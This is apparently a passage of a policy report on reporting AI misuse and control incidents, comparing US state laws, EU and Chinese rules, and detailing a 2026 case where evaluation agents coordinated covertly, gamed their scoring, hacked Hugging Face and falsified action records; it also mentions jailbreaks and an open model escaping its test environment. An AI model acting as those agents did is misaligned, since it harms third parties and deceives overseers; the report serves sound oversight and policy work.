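The paper illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid company. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, so the discovery counts as an incident. Six hours later, the developer calls the agency, which warns the company and passes the attacker's details to the police. The agency opens its investigation 20 days after the report, traces the failure to a new jailbreak, and requires developers to test their models against similar ones.

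An advantage of this definition is that the developer does much of the hard thinking before an emergency. Under the OECD's wording, staff must decide on the spot whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, perhaps without an expert on water systems or viruses to consult. But tying incidents to developers' claims gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each document before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

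A harder problem is that a thwarted plot might not count as reportable under Ortega's definition, which covers failures of the model. Suppose that a developer claims its safeguards prevent people from getting help with toxins, and that in case A the model refuses every request before the developer blocks the account. The developer has nothing to report because the event supports its claim, yet the police would want to know about the would-be poisoner, who is free to try elsewhere.

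The comparison with other sectors is limited in a similar way, because airlines, reactor operators and laboratories mostly report faults in their own equipment and procedures, whereas a misuse report usually concerns an outsider who is hiding something. The older sectors are therefore good precedents for early notice and strong investigative powers, but weaker ones for handling a suspect. Ortega's regime also covers models that escape human control, so it supports treating grave threats separately, whatever their cause.

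### Reports that could help an attacker

Publishing an account of a dangerous event can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge which side gains more. Attackers gain less if they would have learned the information anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if a good defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it quickly and cheaply.

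A detailed public account of misuse, such as how someone got a model's help with a toxin, would be most useful to people skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it themselves. It would be less useful to an expert state laboratory, which does not need the help, or to a complete novice, who cannot use it.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it automatically over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Some viruses have no equivalent of a patch. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, for instance, so publishing how to make a comparable virus would help attackers without helping defenders much. Physical systems can have the same problem. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key locks that many large buildings use, and the only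 complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

The claim that reports are dangerous is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks. If a company publishes the address of a server that criminals used, thousands of other organisations can search their records for it, and the criminals learn only that someone has noticed them. US businesses exchange such information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. In November 2026, CNA reported that the act was due to expire the following month and that the industry considers it central to collective defence.

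According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026), Anthropic included snippets of malicious code and of the prompts it had found in its September 2026 account, but left out the technical details of the biology.

A report of a cyberattack may also describe the jailbreak the attacker used to persuade the model to help, which is the more dangerous part. Wei and Heim note that engineers can patch an ordinary security flaw, while a model's failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. Some variation of a jailbreak may therefore still work after the developer has tried to fix it. A sensible rule for cyber misuse would have the developer share the traces the attacker left widely, but share details of the jailbreak only with those who can act on them.

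### Who can act on a report

Many people can use a report about a discriminatory hiring tool. Employers can choose another product, rejected applicants can sue, and journalists can look for more victims. Almost none of these people could do anything about the account in case A.

Investigators may need the power to demand bank and telephone records to find the person behind the misuse. They may also need secret intelligence to judge whether a request matches a known weapons programme. In the War on the Rocks essay *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that knowledge of how hostile groups seek weapons capabilities is highly classified, and that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological threats.

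Hersman's example of the harm comes from June 2026. On June 12 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. The company disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which officials and the company invented the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts.

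The US government has since accepted part of this reasoning. Its AI task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, agreed in October to create ways for developers to warn early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The members did not discuss any new law.

Reports can also be useful to recipients outside government. In a cyberattack, software makers, security firms and victims can respond without secret intelligence. Even in a biological case, other AI developers can check their own accounts for the same customer. The argument supports a short list of recipients for the most sensitive reports, but that list should include companies.

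### Leads and statistics

Regulators of routine incidents need rates because raw counts are hard to interpret. For driverless cars, they can divide crashes by miles driven to compare companies. For most other uses of AI, nobody knows the number to divide by, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*.

This matters less for a poisoning plot, because an official needs the details of the particular case quickly. An official who learned that such plots occur in one conversation per billion would not know whether the person reported last night had already bought the ingredients.

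The two purposes also require different forms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, recommends replacing narrative text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. That protects privacy and works well for common events. But only a handful of biological cases are known, so a category broad enough to conceal any one of them would give an investigator very little information, and the narrative is what the investigator needs most.

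Few biological cases have been published. Anthropic has published five. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), Google disclosed in September 2026 that someone had asked its Gemini model for a "complete, step-by-step technical guide" to making weaponised biological agents. But how rare such cases are depends on where one sets the threshold. Hundreds of people reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and if developers had to report every such question, investigators would again have many reports to sort through. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near-misses in medicine may occur up to 300 times as often as harm.

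A case becomes a lead only after someone has screened out users who were only curious or careless. The developer is best placed to do this because it has users' conversations, but it also has an interest in finding little to report.

### Cyber, chemical and biological misuse compared

Chemical weapons are the hardest of the three to assess because there is so little published evidence. According to Mint, none of the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's 2026 account is chemical. Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss chemical weapons either, but their questions about defences apply as easily to poisons as to viruses.

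| | Cyber | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do cases occur? | Often; companies have published many | Unknown; the published evidence is mostly questions about poisons | Rarely, as far as anyone has published; intent is usually unclear |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, in the form of a patch within weeks | No patch; suppliers can restrict ingredients, and doctors can treat some poisonings | Sometimes a vaccine or drug, but it takes much longer; for some viruses, none |
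| Who defends? | Software makers, security firms and anyone who runs a network | Police, chemical suppliers and hospitals | Health agencies, laboratories, intelligence services and police |
| Who gains more from published details? | Usually defenders, once a patch is ready | Probably attackers | Usually attackers, unless a treatment can follow quickly |

Chemical and biological attacks also leave different amounts of time to respond. A poison can kill within hours but does not spread from person to person, so a report about a planned chemical attack is most useful before the attack. Health agencies can still limit an epidemic weeks after it starts. Ortega cites Singapore, which contained SARS within 11 weeks in 2003. A late report of a biological attack is therefore still useful, though an early one is far more useful.

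The differences between cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse are a reason to handle them separately. In cyber cases, defenders already have ways to share information, and a strict secrecy rule could delay warnings to other targets. Hersman, discussing biology, warns that solutions built for cyber threats will not suit more sensitive kinds of misuse.

### Dual-use work blurs the categories

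A rule about misuse only works if someone can recognise the misuse, which is often impossible in dual-use biology. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the biology cases "an incredibly nuanced situation", in remarks quoted by Capital FM. He added that nobody announces that they want to kill everybody.

Anthropic could read many of the conversations in its five cases and discussed them in a 154-page report. The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company still gave uncertainty about the researchers' intent as a reason for not naming their institutions or countries. If Anthropic could not decide whether these scientists meant harm, a junior employee with a 24-hour deadline is unlikely to do better. Cautious developers might report innocent researchers to the intelligence services, while less cautious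 ones might use the uncertainty as an excuse to report nobody.

Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. An organisation that knows only that an AI agent has attacked it can hardly tell whether the attack was misuse or a control incident. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Response*, avoid the problem by putting misuse and malfunction in one category.

Supporters of separate rules can reply that other fields do not make reporting depend on motive. A laboratory must notify the NIH when an organism escapes, whether through carelessness or sabotage. A rule for AI could likewise depend on facts a developer can observe: what help the person sought, how much the model gave, and whether the person hid their identity or purpose. Investigators could look into intent later.

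This reply is convincing, but it changes the proposal. The category would then cover dangerous assistance regardless of who received it, so some reports would involve harmless scientists. Those scientists would need protection from the consequences of being reported, even though they were not accused of wrongdoing.

### Secrecy and public knowledge

If companies came to feel that telling the government through a confidential channel was enough, they might publish less, reducing the little that the public now learns from developers' own accounts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that when reports stay inside the developers, outsiders cannot analyse them, hold the companies accountable or build public awareness of the risks. Reports that the government kept secret would have much the same effect.

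The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement gives some idea of the problem. The Forum reports that information exchanged in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies, but its brief does not describe any of these improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) reviewed the agreement and found the details of how it works unclear.

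Separate treatment could also tempt developers to put embarrassing safety failures in the secret category by describing them as matters of national security. Wei and Heim describe research on a similar problem with US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Companies used the exemption to stay silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

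One reply is that confidentiality brings in information that would otherwise never leave the company. Without it, a blocked biological plot would often go unreported. Governments can also release part of a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and for the courts. It cites European aviation law, which makes reporting mandatory but also requires identifying details to be removed and protects those who report from punishment.

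Anthropic's own publication also supports this reply. It described a proposal to alter the chikungunya virus at a military institute without naming the institute or explaining how to do the work. If a company can publish that much, a government presumably can too. The objection is therefore strong against a channel that never publishes anything, but weaker against one that publishes edited reports after a delay.

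### Open models and agents

Rules for frontier developers do not reach everyone who can cause harm. Matias and Zhang (2026), researchers associated with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, raise this objection in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a policy memo responding to New York's new law on frontier models. They explain that the law defines such models by the money and computing power needed to train them. An efficient smaller model may fall below the threshold and still be dangerous once someone connects it to tools and lets it act alone.

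In a June 2026 experiment, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and adapt its strategy as it spread. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

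Developers of open models often have nothing to report because they cannot see how people use the models. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting instead of by training compute. They also argue that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, and that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Their remedies include reducing the burden of filing reports and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest.

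Ortega leaves open models out of the security-critical proposal, suggesting only that the company hosting such a model might be the one to report. This is a serious gap. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

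The objection applies equally to a general reporting system that relied on developers, which would miss the same cases, so it is not a reason to reject separate rules. But a channel for serious misuse should accept reports from hosting companies, security firms, chemical suppliers and laboratories as well. If someone runs an open model on a private computer, a supplier who becomes suspicious may be the only person able to report anything. US aviation shows the value of using several sources. A central system supplies most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone account for 7 percent of the records, according to Wei and Heim.

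### One system for every incident

Critics of separate rules can also point out that a single system could treat serious cases more strictly. The best-known proposal for a single framework is *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its "hybrid" national framework would combine compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people in the field, and reports from the public, with common minimum requirements. An independent board would investigate significant incidents.

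Their main worry is that reporting rules will be fragmented. US states adopted a list of serious reportable events in healthcare in different ways, which made it difficult to assemble national figures. In cybersecurity, Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. A company that has just discovered a plot should not be delayed by having to work out which form to file.

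Dixon and Frase say lawmakers should consider the type and scale of harm when deciding which incidents to make reportable, but they leave the meaning of "significant" for later work and do not set out tiers of severity. Tiers would fit easily into their framework. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how this might work. It proposes eight criteria for judging any AI incident, and immediate escalation if a model has assisted with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even before anyone has confirmed harm.

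A single office can also take reports for several agencies, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does. It receives reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the agencies responsible, so callers do not need to know who should handle their report.

Dixon and Frase want reporting to promote transparency and produce comparable data, but a report about a toxin plot needs secrecy and a quick investigation. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Adding a police investigation would sharpen this conflict. If dozens of officials and outside researchers can read the common database, a severity label will not prevent a working jailbreak from reaching people who would misuse it.

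It would probably be better to receive all reports through the same channel but handle these ones separately. Staff who received the report in case A would immediately pass it to a small team with security clearance and legal powers, and the general database would record only that a serious attempt had occurred. The team would usually release information about cyber cases sooner, because other potential victims need to know what traces the attacker leaves while the attack is still under way.

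## Which cases must be reported under the laws now in force?

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has had a reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, while China relies mainly on broader rules for online services and cybersecurity. The American and European duties mostly apply only after someone has been harmed, so they exclude much of the misuse developers have found so far.

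### The definition that three states share

The California law, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must report every "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
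2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack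 or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

The oversight condition excludes most of the cyber misuse that companies have disclosed. Criminals who choose the victims and review the results are supervising the model, so an attack they direct would probably not count even if it cost $2 billion. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is less clear, because people made perhaps four to six main decisions in each hacking campaign, by Anthropic's estimate. A court would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight.

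The law also excludes risks from information publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. If a model repeated textbook chemistry to a poisoner, the developer could argue that this created no catastrophic risk.

The second part of the definition is less clear about how much harm it requires. Arnold and Llerena read it as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The words might also cover smaller harm from a danger of that size, such as three deaths in an attack with a pathogen that could have killed thousands. On either reading, an attack that the developer stopped before it caused harm does not count.

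New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition as California. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois's SB 315 also copies California's definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

### Deadlines and recipients

A report in California needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer must send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where members of the public can also report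 incidents.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same four items but allows only 72 hours to report. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit, and reports there go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

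| Law | In force | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases |
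| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | European AI Office |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois will delay some other duties until 2028, including the independent audits that no other state requires.

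California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report but does not face that penalty. Developers of models below the computing threshold may report voluntarily. Based on published estimates, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere below that threshold.

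Two other provisions of SB 53 can bring information to the state before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even before an incident occurs. Neither provision requires a company to report a customer who sought help with a weapon.

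The reporting thresholds may not change soon. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. New York has more flexibility because its new office can make rules and will recommend changes to the law in annual reports starting in 2028.

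### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires these providers to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

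Sidhu and colleagues set out the Act's definition of a serious incident. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

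The EU definition is much wider than California's for harm that has already happened. It has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the word "indirectly" could cover harm that a criminal causes with a model's help. But it does not include near-misses.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, defines "without undue delay" more precisely. The version published in July 2025 gives signatories two days to send a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Article 73 of the Act sets similar limits of two, ten and 15 days, but it applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, not to models themselves.

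In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. Schwab and colleagues report that a defined group of providers will now send their incident reports directly to the AI Office, and that the reporting periods stay the same. The amendment does not change whether a thwarted attack must be reported.

### China and other countries

China's rules depend less on the amount of harm. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, applies when a provider discovers that a user is engaging in illegal activity. The provider must restrict or end the service, keep records and report to the authorities. China also has general rules for cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and give most network operators four hours to report a significant incident. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of an early draft of those rules, describes the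 Cyberspace Administration's attempt to combine scattered duties and prepare for more advanced AI. These duties apply to services and networks in China, so they are little help in determining what an American developer must do when it finds misuse elsewhere. They are also part of a system of state control over online speech, and the review found that the main AI rules dealt mostly with reporting unlawful content.

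Most other governments impose no comparable duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Reporting duties there usually come from older regimes and apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms. A bank may therefore have to report an AI-assisted theft, but the developer of the model used in the theft does not have to report anything.

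### The four cases

The table applies these rules to the four cases from the start of the report, assuming that each model is large enough for the law to cover and, for the last column, that the service operates in China.

| Case | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocked toxin account | No | No | Yes, if the conduct was illegal |
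| B: hospital break-ins | No | Probably | Yes |
| C: flaw in several models | No | No | No clear duty |
| D: agent attacks a company | Arguable | Possibly | Unclear for the developer |

Nobody has suffered harm in case A, so the first three parts of the state definition and the whole EU definition do not apply. The fourth part of the state definition requires the model itself to have deceived the developer, and here only the account holder may have done so. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. A developer that believes the account holder is about to poison someone could call the police, but SB 53 does not require it to.

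*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies the reliance on confirmed harm as a general weakness of both SB 53 and the EU Act. A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn whether anyone used the weapon, because the harm happens outside its systems. The paper found only one trigger in either law that does not require confirmed harm, the fourth part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

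Case B's losses are a few million dollars, far below California's threshold, and people directed the attack. In the EU, losses of that size would probably count as serious harm to property, and the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches may also apply. But the developer can report only what it knows, and it may not know that the intruders got into a hospital.

Case C is not reportable under the state or EU rules because the flaw, however dangerous, has not yet led to an incident. In case D, the EU duty depends on how much the attacked company lost, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers an unreleased model that the developer used only in tests. The state duty depends on whether the agent deceived its developer, and the Hugging Face breach shows that this is hard to decide.

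A developer that spends weeks watching someone plan a mass poisoning does not have to report the plan if it is blocked, but much smaller harms can be reportable. California would require a report if a frontier model controlling a warehouse robot escaped its operator's control and broke a worker's wrist, because that part of the definition covers a loss of control that causes bodily injury and sets no minimum number of victims. In the EU, a discriminatory decision about a job applicant can qualify as a reportable breach of fundamental rights. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a shop whose customer records are stolen may have to report the theft.

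On the facts Anthropic published, SB 53 would not have required a report on any of the company's five biology cases from 2026, because no one was hurt. It also would not have required reports on the company's cyber cases, because people chose the targets and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The first prominent test of these laws involved a control incident, not misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. KQED reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a closed environment, whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. ExploitGym requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40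 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had received impossible tasks.

OpenAI later let three outside investigators study what the agents did. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest independent account.

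The trouble started before the attack, when an agent gained administrator access to the package service on June 26. On July 4, heavy activity by agents caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, set up a fresh copy of the service and allowed experiments to restart on July 7. The next day, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began using the new copy as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

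The agents were mostly trying to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct data without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the data and passed. Instead, they organised projects to find out how the scoring worked, and one of these led them to Hugging Face.

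On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face account passwords exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they obtained private software and database records. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped for reasons investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. According to KQED, it did this without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

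Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They still joined because they expected the information to help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scoring program, and none wrote about deceiving people.

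These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, many of them enormous, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators were sometimes slow to notice. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information, although the investigators state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

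### Did California law require a report?

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July 2026 that it arguably did not. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth part of the definition could apply.

The agents may have used deception, since they tried to pass a test by forbidden means. But they may also have used every available method and hidden nothing, and in July the public did not know which was true. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED, however, writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought the last element would be the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited losses is far less severe than mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

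The METR and Redwood investigation, published in August, strengthens the argument for a report because it established that some agents falsified their records, which is deception on almost any definition. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, while the law refers to the developer's "controls or monitoring". That reply is weak if the company uses the same records to supervise its agents. The agents also misled Hugging Face, for example by giving a malicious change to its software a harmless-sounding description, but deceiving another company does not count under this part of the law.

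The evidence on catastrophic risk is stronger too. It was known in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into a company, and by the end of August that hundreds of them had coordinated the attack without any person directing them. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one of three routes to catastrophe. A court might still find that the attack increased the risk too little to require a report. This uncertainty is a defect in a reporting law, because a company has 15 days to decide whether it must report, and investigators needed more than a month to establish the facts. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that the law requires a company to already have the information that its report should supply.

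OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach, so the government did not need SB 53 to learn of it. The New York and Illinois laws would have raised the same doubt and set a shorter deadline.

State officials have since sought the facts in other ways. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. California's attorney general issued one in October and sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

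The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control during tests, a figure OpenAI had given the state. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general calls the breach the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". No court has ruled on the allegations.

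### OpenAI's voluntary policy

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish more reports of unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems (The Standard, 2026). The policy covers incidents at every stage from development to public use, even if they are isolated and harmed no one. OpenAI published six reports with the announcement, including one about a model that created a source on the internet and cited it as evidence for its answer.

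This threshold is much lower than SB 53's, and it would cover case D. But all the categories that The Standard lists concern what a model does on its own, not deliberate misuse by a customer, so the policy gives no assurance that OpenAI would disclose case A or B. OpenAI publishes selected misuse cases in separate reports but does not promise to include every serious one. Because the policy is voluntary, OpenAI can change it at any time.

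### Proposals for wider triggers

Arnold and Llerena want the law to base reporting requirements on how much the government or the public would learn about risk from an event. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would always have to be reported, even if nobody was hurt. They also want the law to cover unreleased models more fully, since developers often use their most capable systems internally first and with fewer safeguards.

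Arnold and Llerena want regulators to ask for more than a short description. After the Hugging Face breach, officials would have needed to know how hard the closed environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and when it warned the victims. Because nobody can list every useful question in advance, they recommend powers to investigate and to update the reporting rules.

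To limit the burden, they suggest a brief notice first and a full report after the emergency. Companies could combine and anonymise less urgent events in periodic reports. They warn against making the reporting duty depend on risk assessments whose content the law does not specify, because a company could then avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* offers a test that fits misuse more closely. It would justify action before any harm occurs if three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Case A clearly meets the third condition. Whether it meets the first two depends on what the account holder already has at home, which the developer cannot see. The test would work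 better if reasonable suspicion were enough to meet the second condition, since the authorities may be able to find out the rest.

Existing laws also deal poorly with harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 and the EU Act and found no way to combine related incidents that are each below the threshold. If criminals used the same flaw to rob 1,000 small firms of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but California's threshold applies to a single incident. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near-misses and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* compares countries on whether they cover near-misses and precursors of major risks, separately from whether they have any reporting duty.

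There are good arguments for keeping the triggers narrow. Broad ones could discourage voluntary sharing and swamp officials with notices, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. A narrow law may also be the only kind a legislature can pass. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong and that he had worked with the governor on a bill the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt and approved SB 53 after the legislature softened it to overcome industry opposition.

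The argument about volume is less persuasive for control incidents than for misuse. OpenAI counted about 80 losses of control, and a small state office could read that many short notices. A duty to report every question about poisons would produce far more notices and expose many innocent users to investigation. A rule for misuse therefore needs to require stronger suspicion, but it need not require that harm has occurred. The rule could apply when someone persistently seeks substantial help with a weapon and hides the purpose, whether or not the model complies.

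Arnold and Llerena's proposal does not go quite that far. If the model in case A gave real help before the developer blocked the account, the event would be reportable because it would reveal a failed safeguard and perhaps a dangerous ability. If the model refused every request, the proposal would leave the same gap as Ortega's, because the model would have done nothing unexpected.

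## Who should receive the reports, and when should a case be passed on?

No single office in the United States has all the legal powers, technical knowledge, secret intelligence and developers' trust needed to handle a report of serious misuse. This favours one well-known point of entry that passes each case to the right specialists, rather than one agency that does everything. Developers should review each case before passing it on, because almost everyone an automatic filter flags will be innocent.

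### Seven design choices

From their study of nine US industries, Wei and Heim derived seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make:

- the goal, which can be to learn from events or to hold someone accountable for them;
- who submits the reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident, which may concern safety, rights or security;
- how far the risk has developed, from a hazard through a near-miss to actual harm;
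- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

Who should receive reports depends largely on what the reports are for. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually run the compulsory systems because they can punish companies. Agencies without that power tend to run the voluntary ones, and people may tell them more because they can't punish anyone. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator handed to NASA, an agency that does not regulate airlines. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A regulator may also prefer not to ask for reports if a large number would make its supervision look poor.

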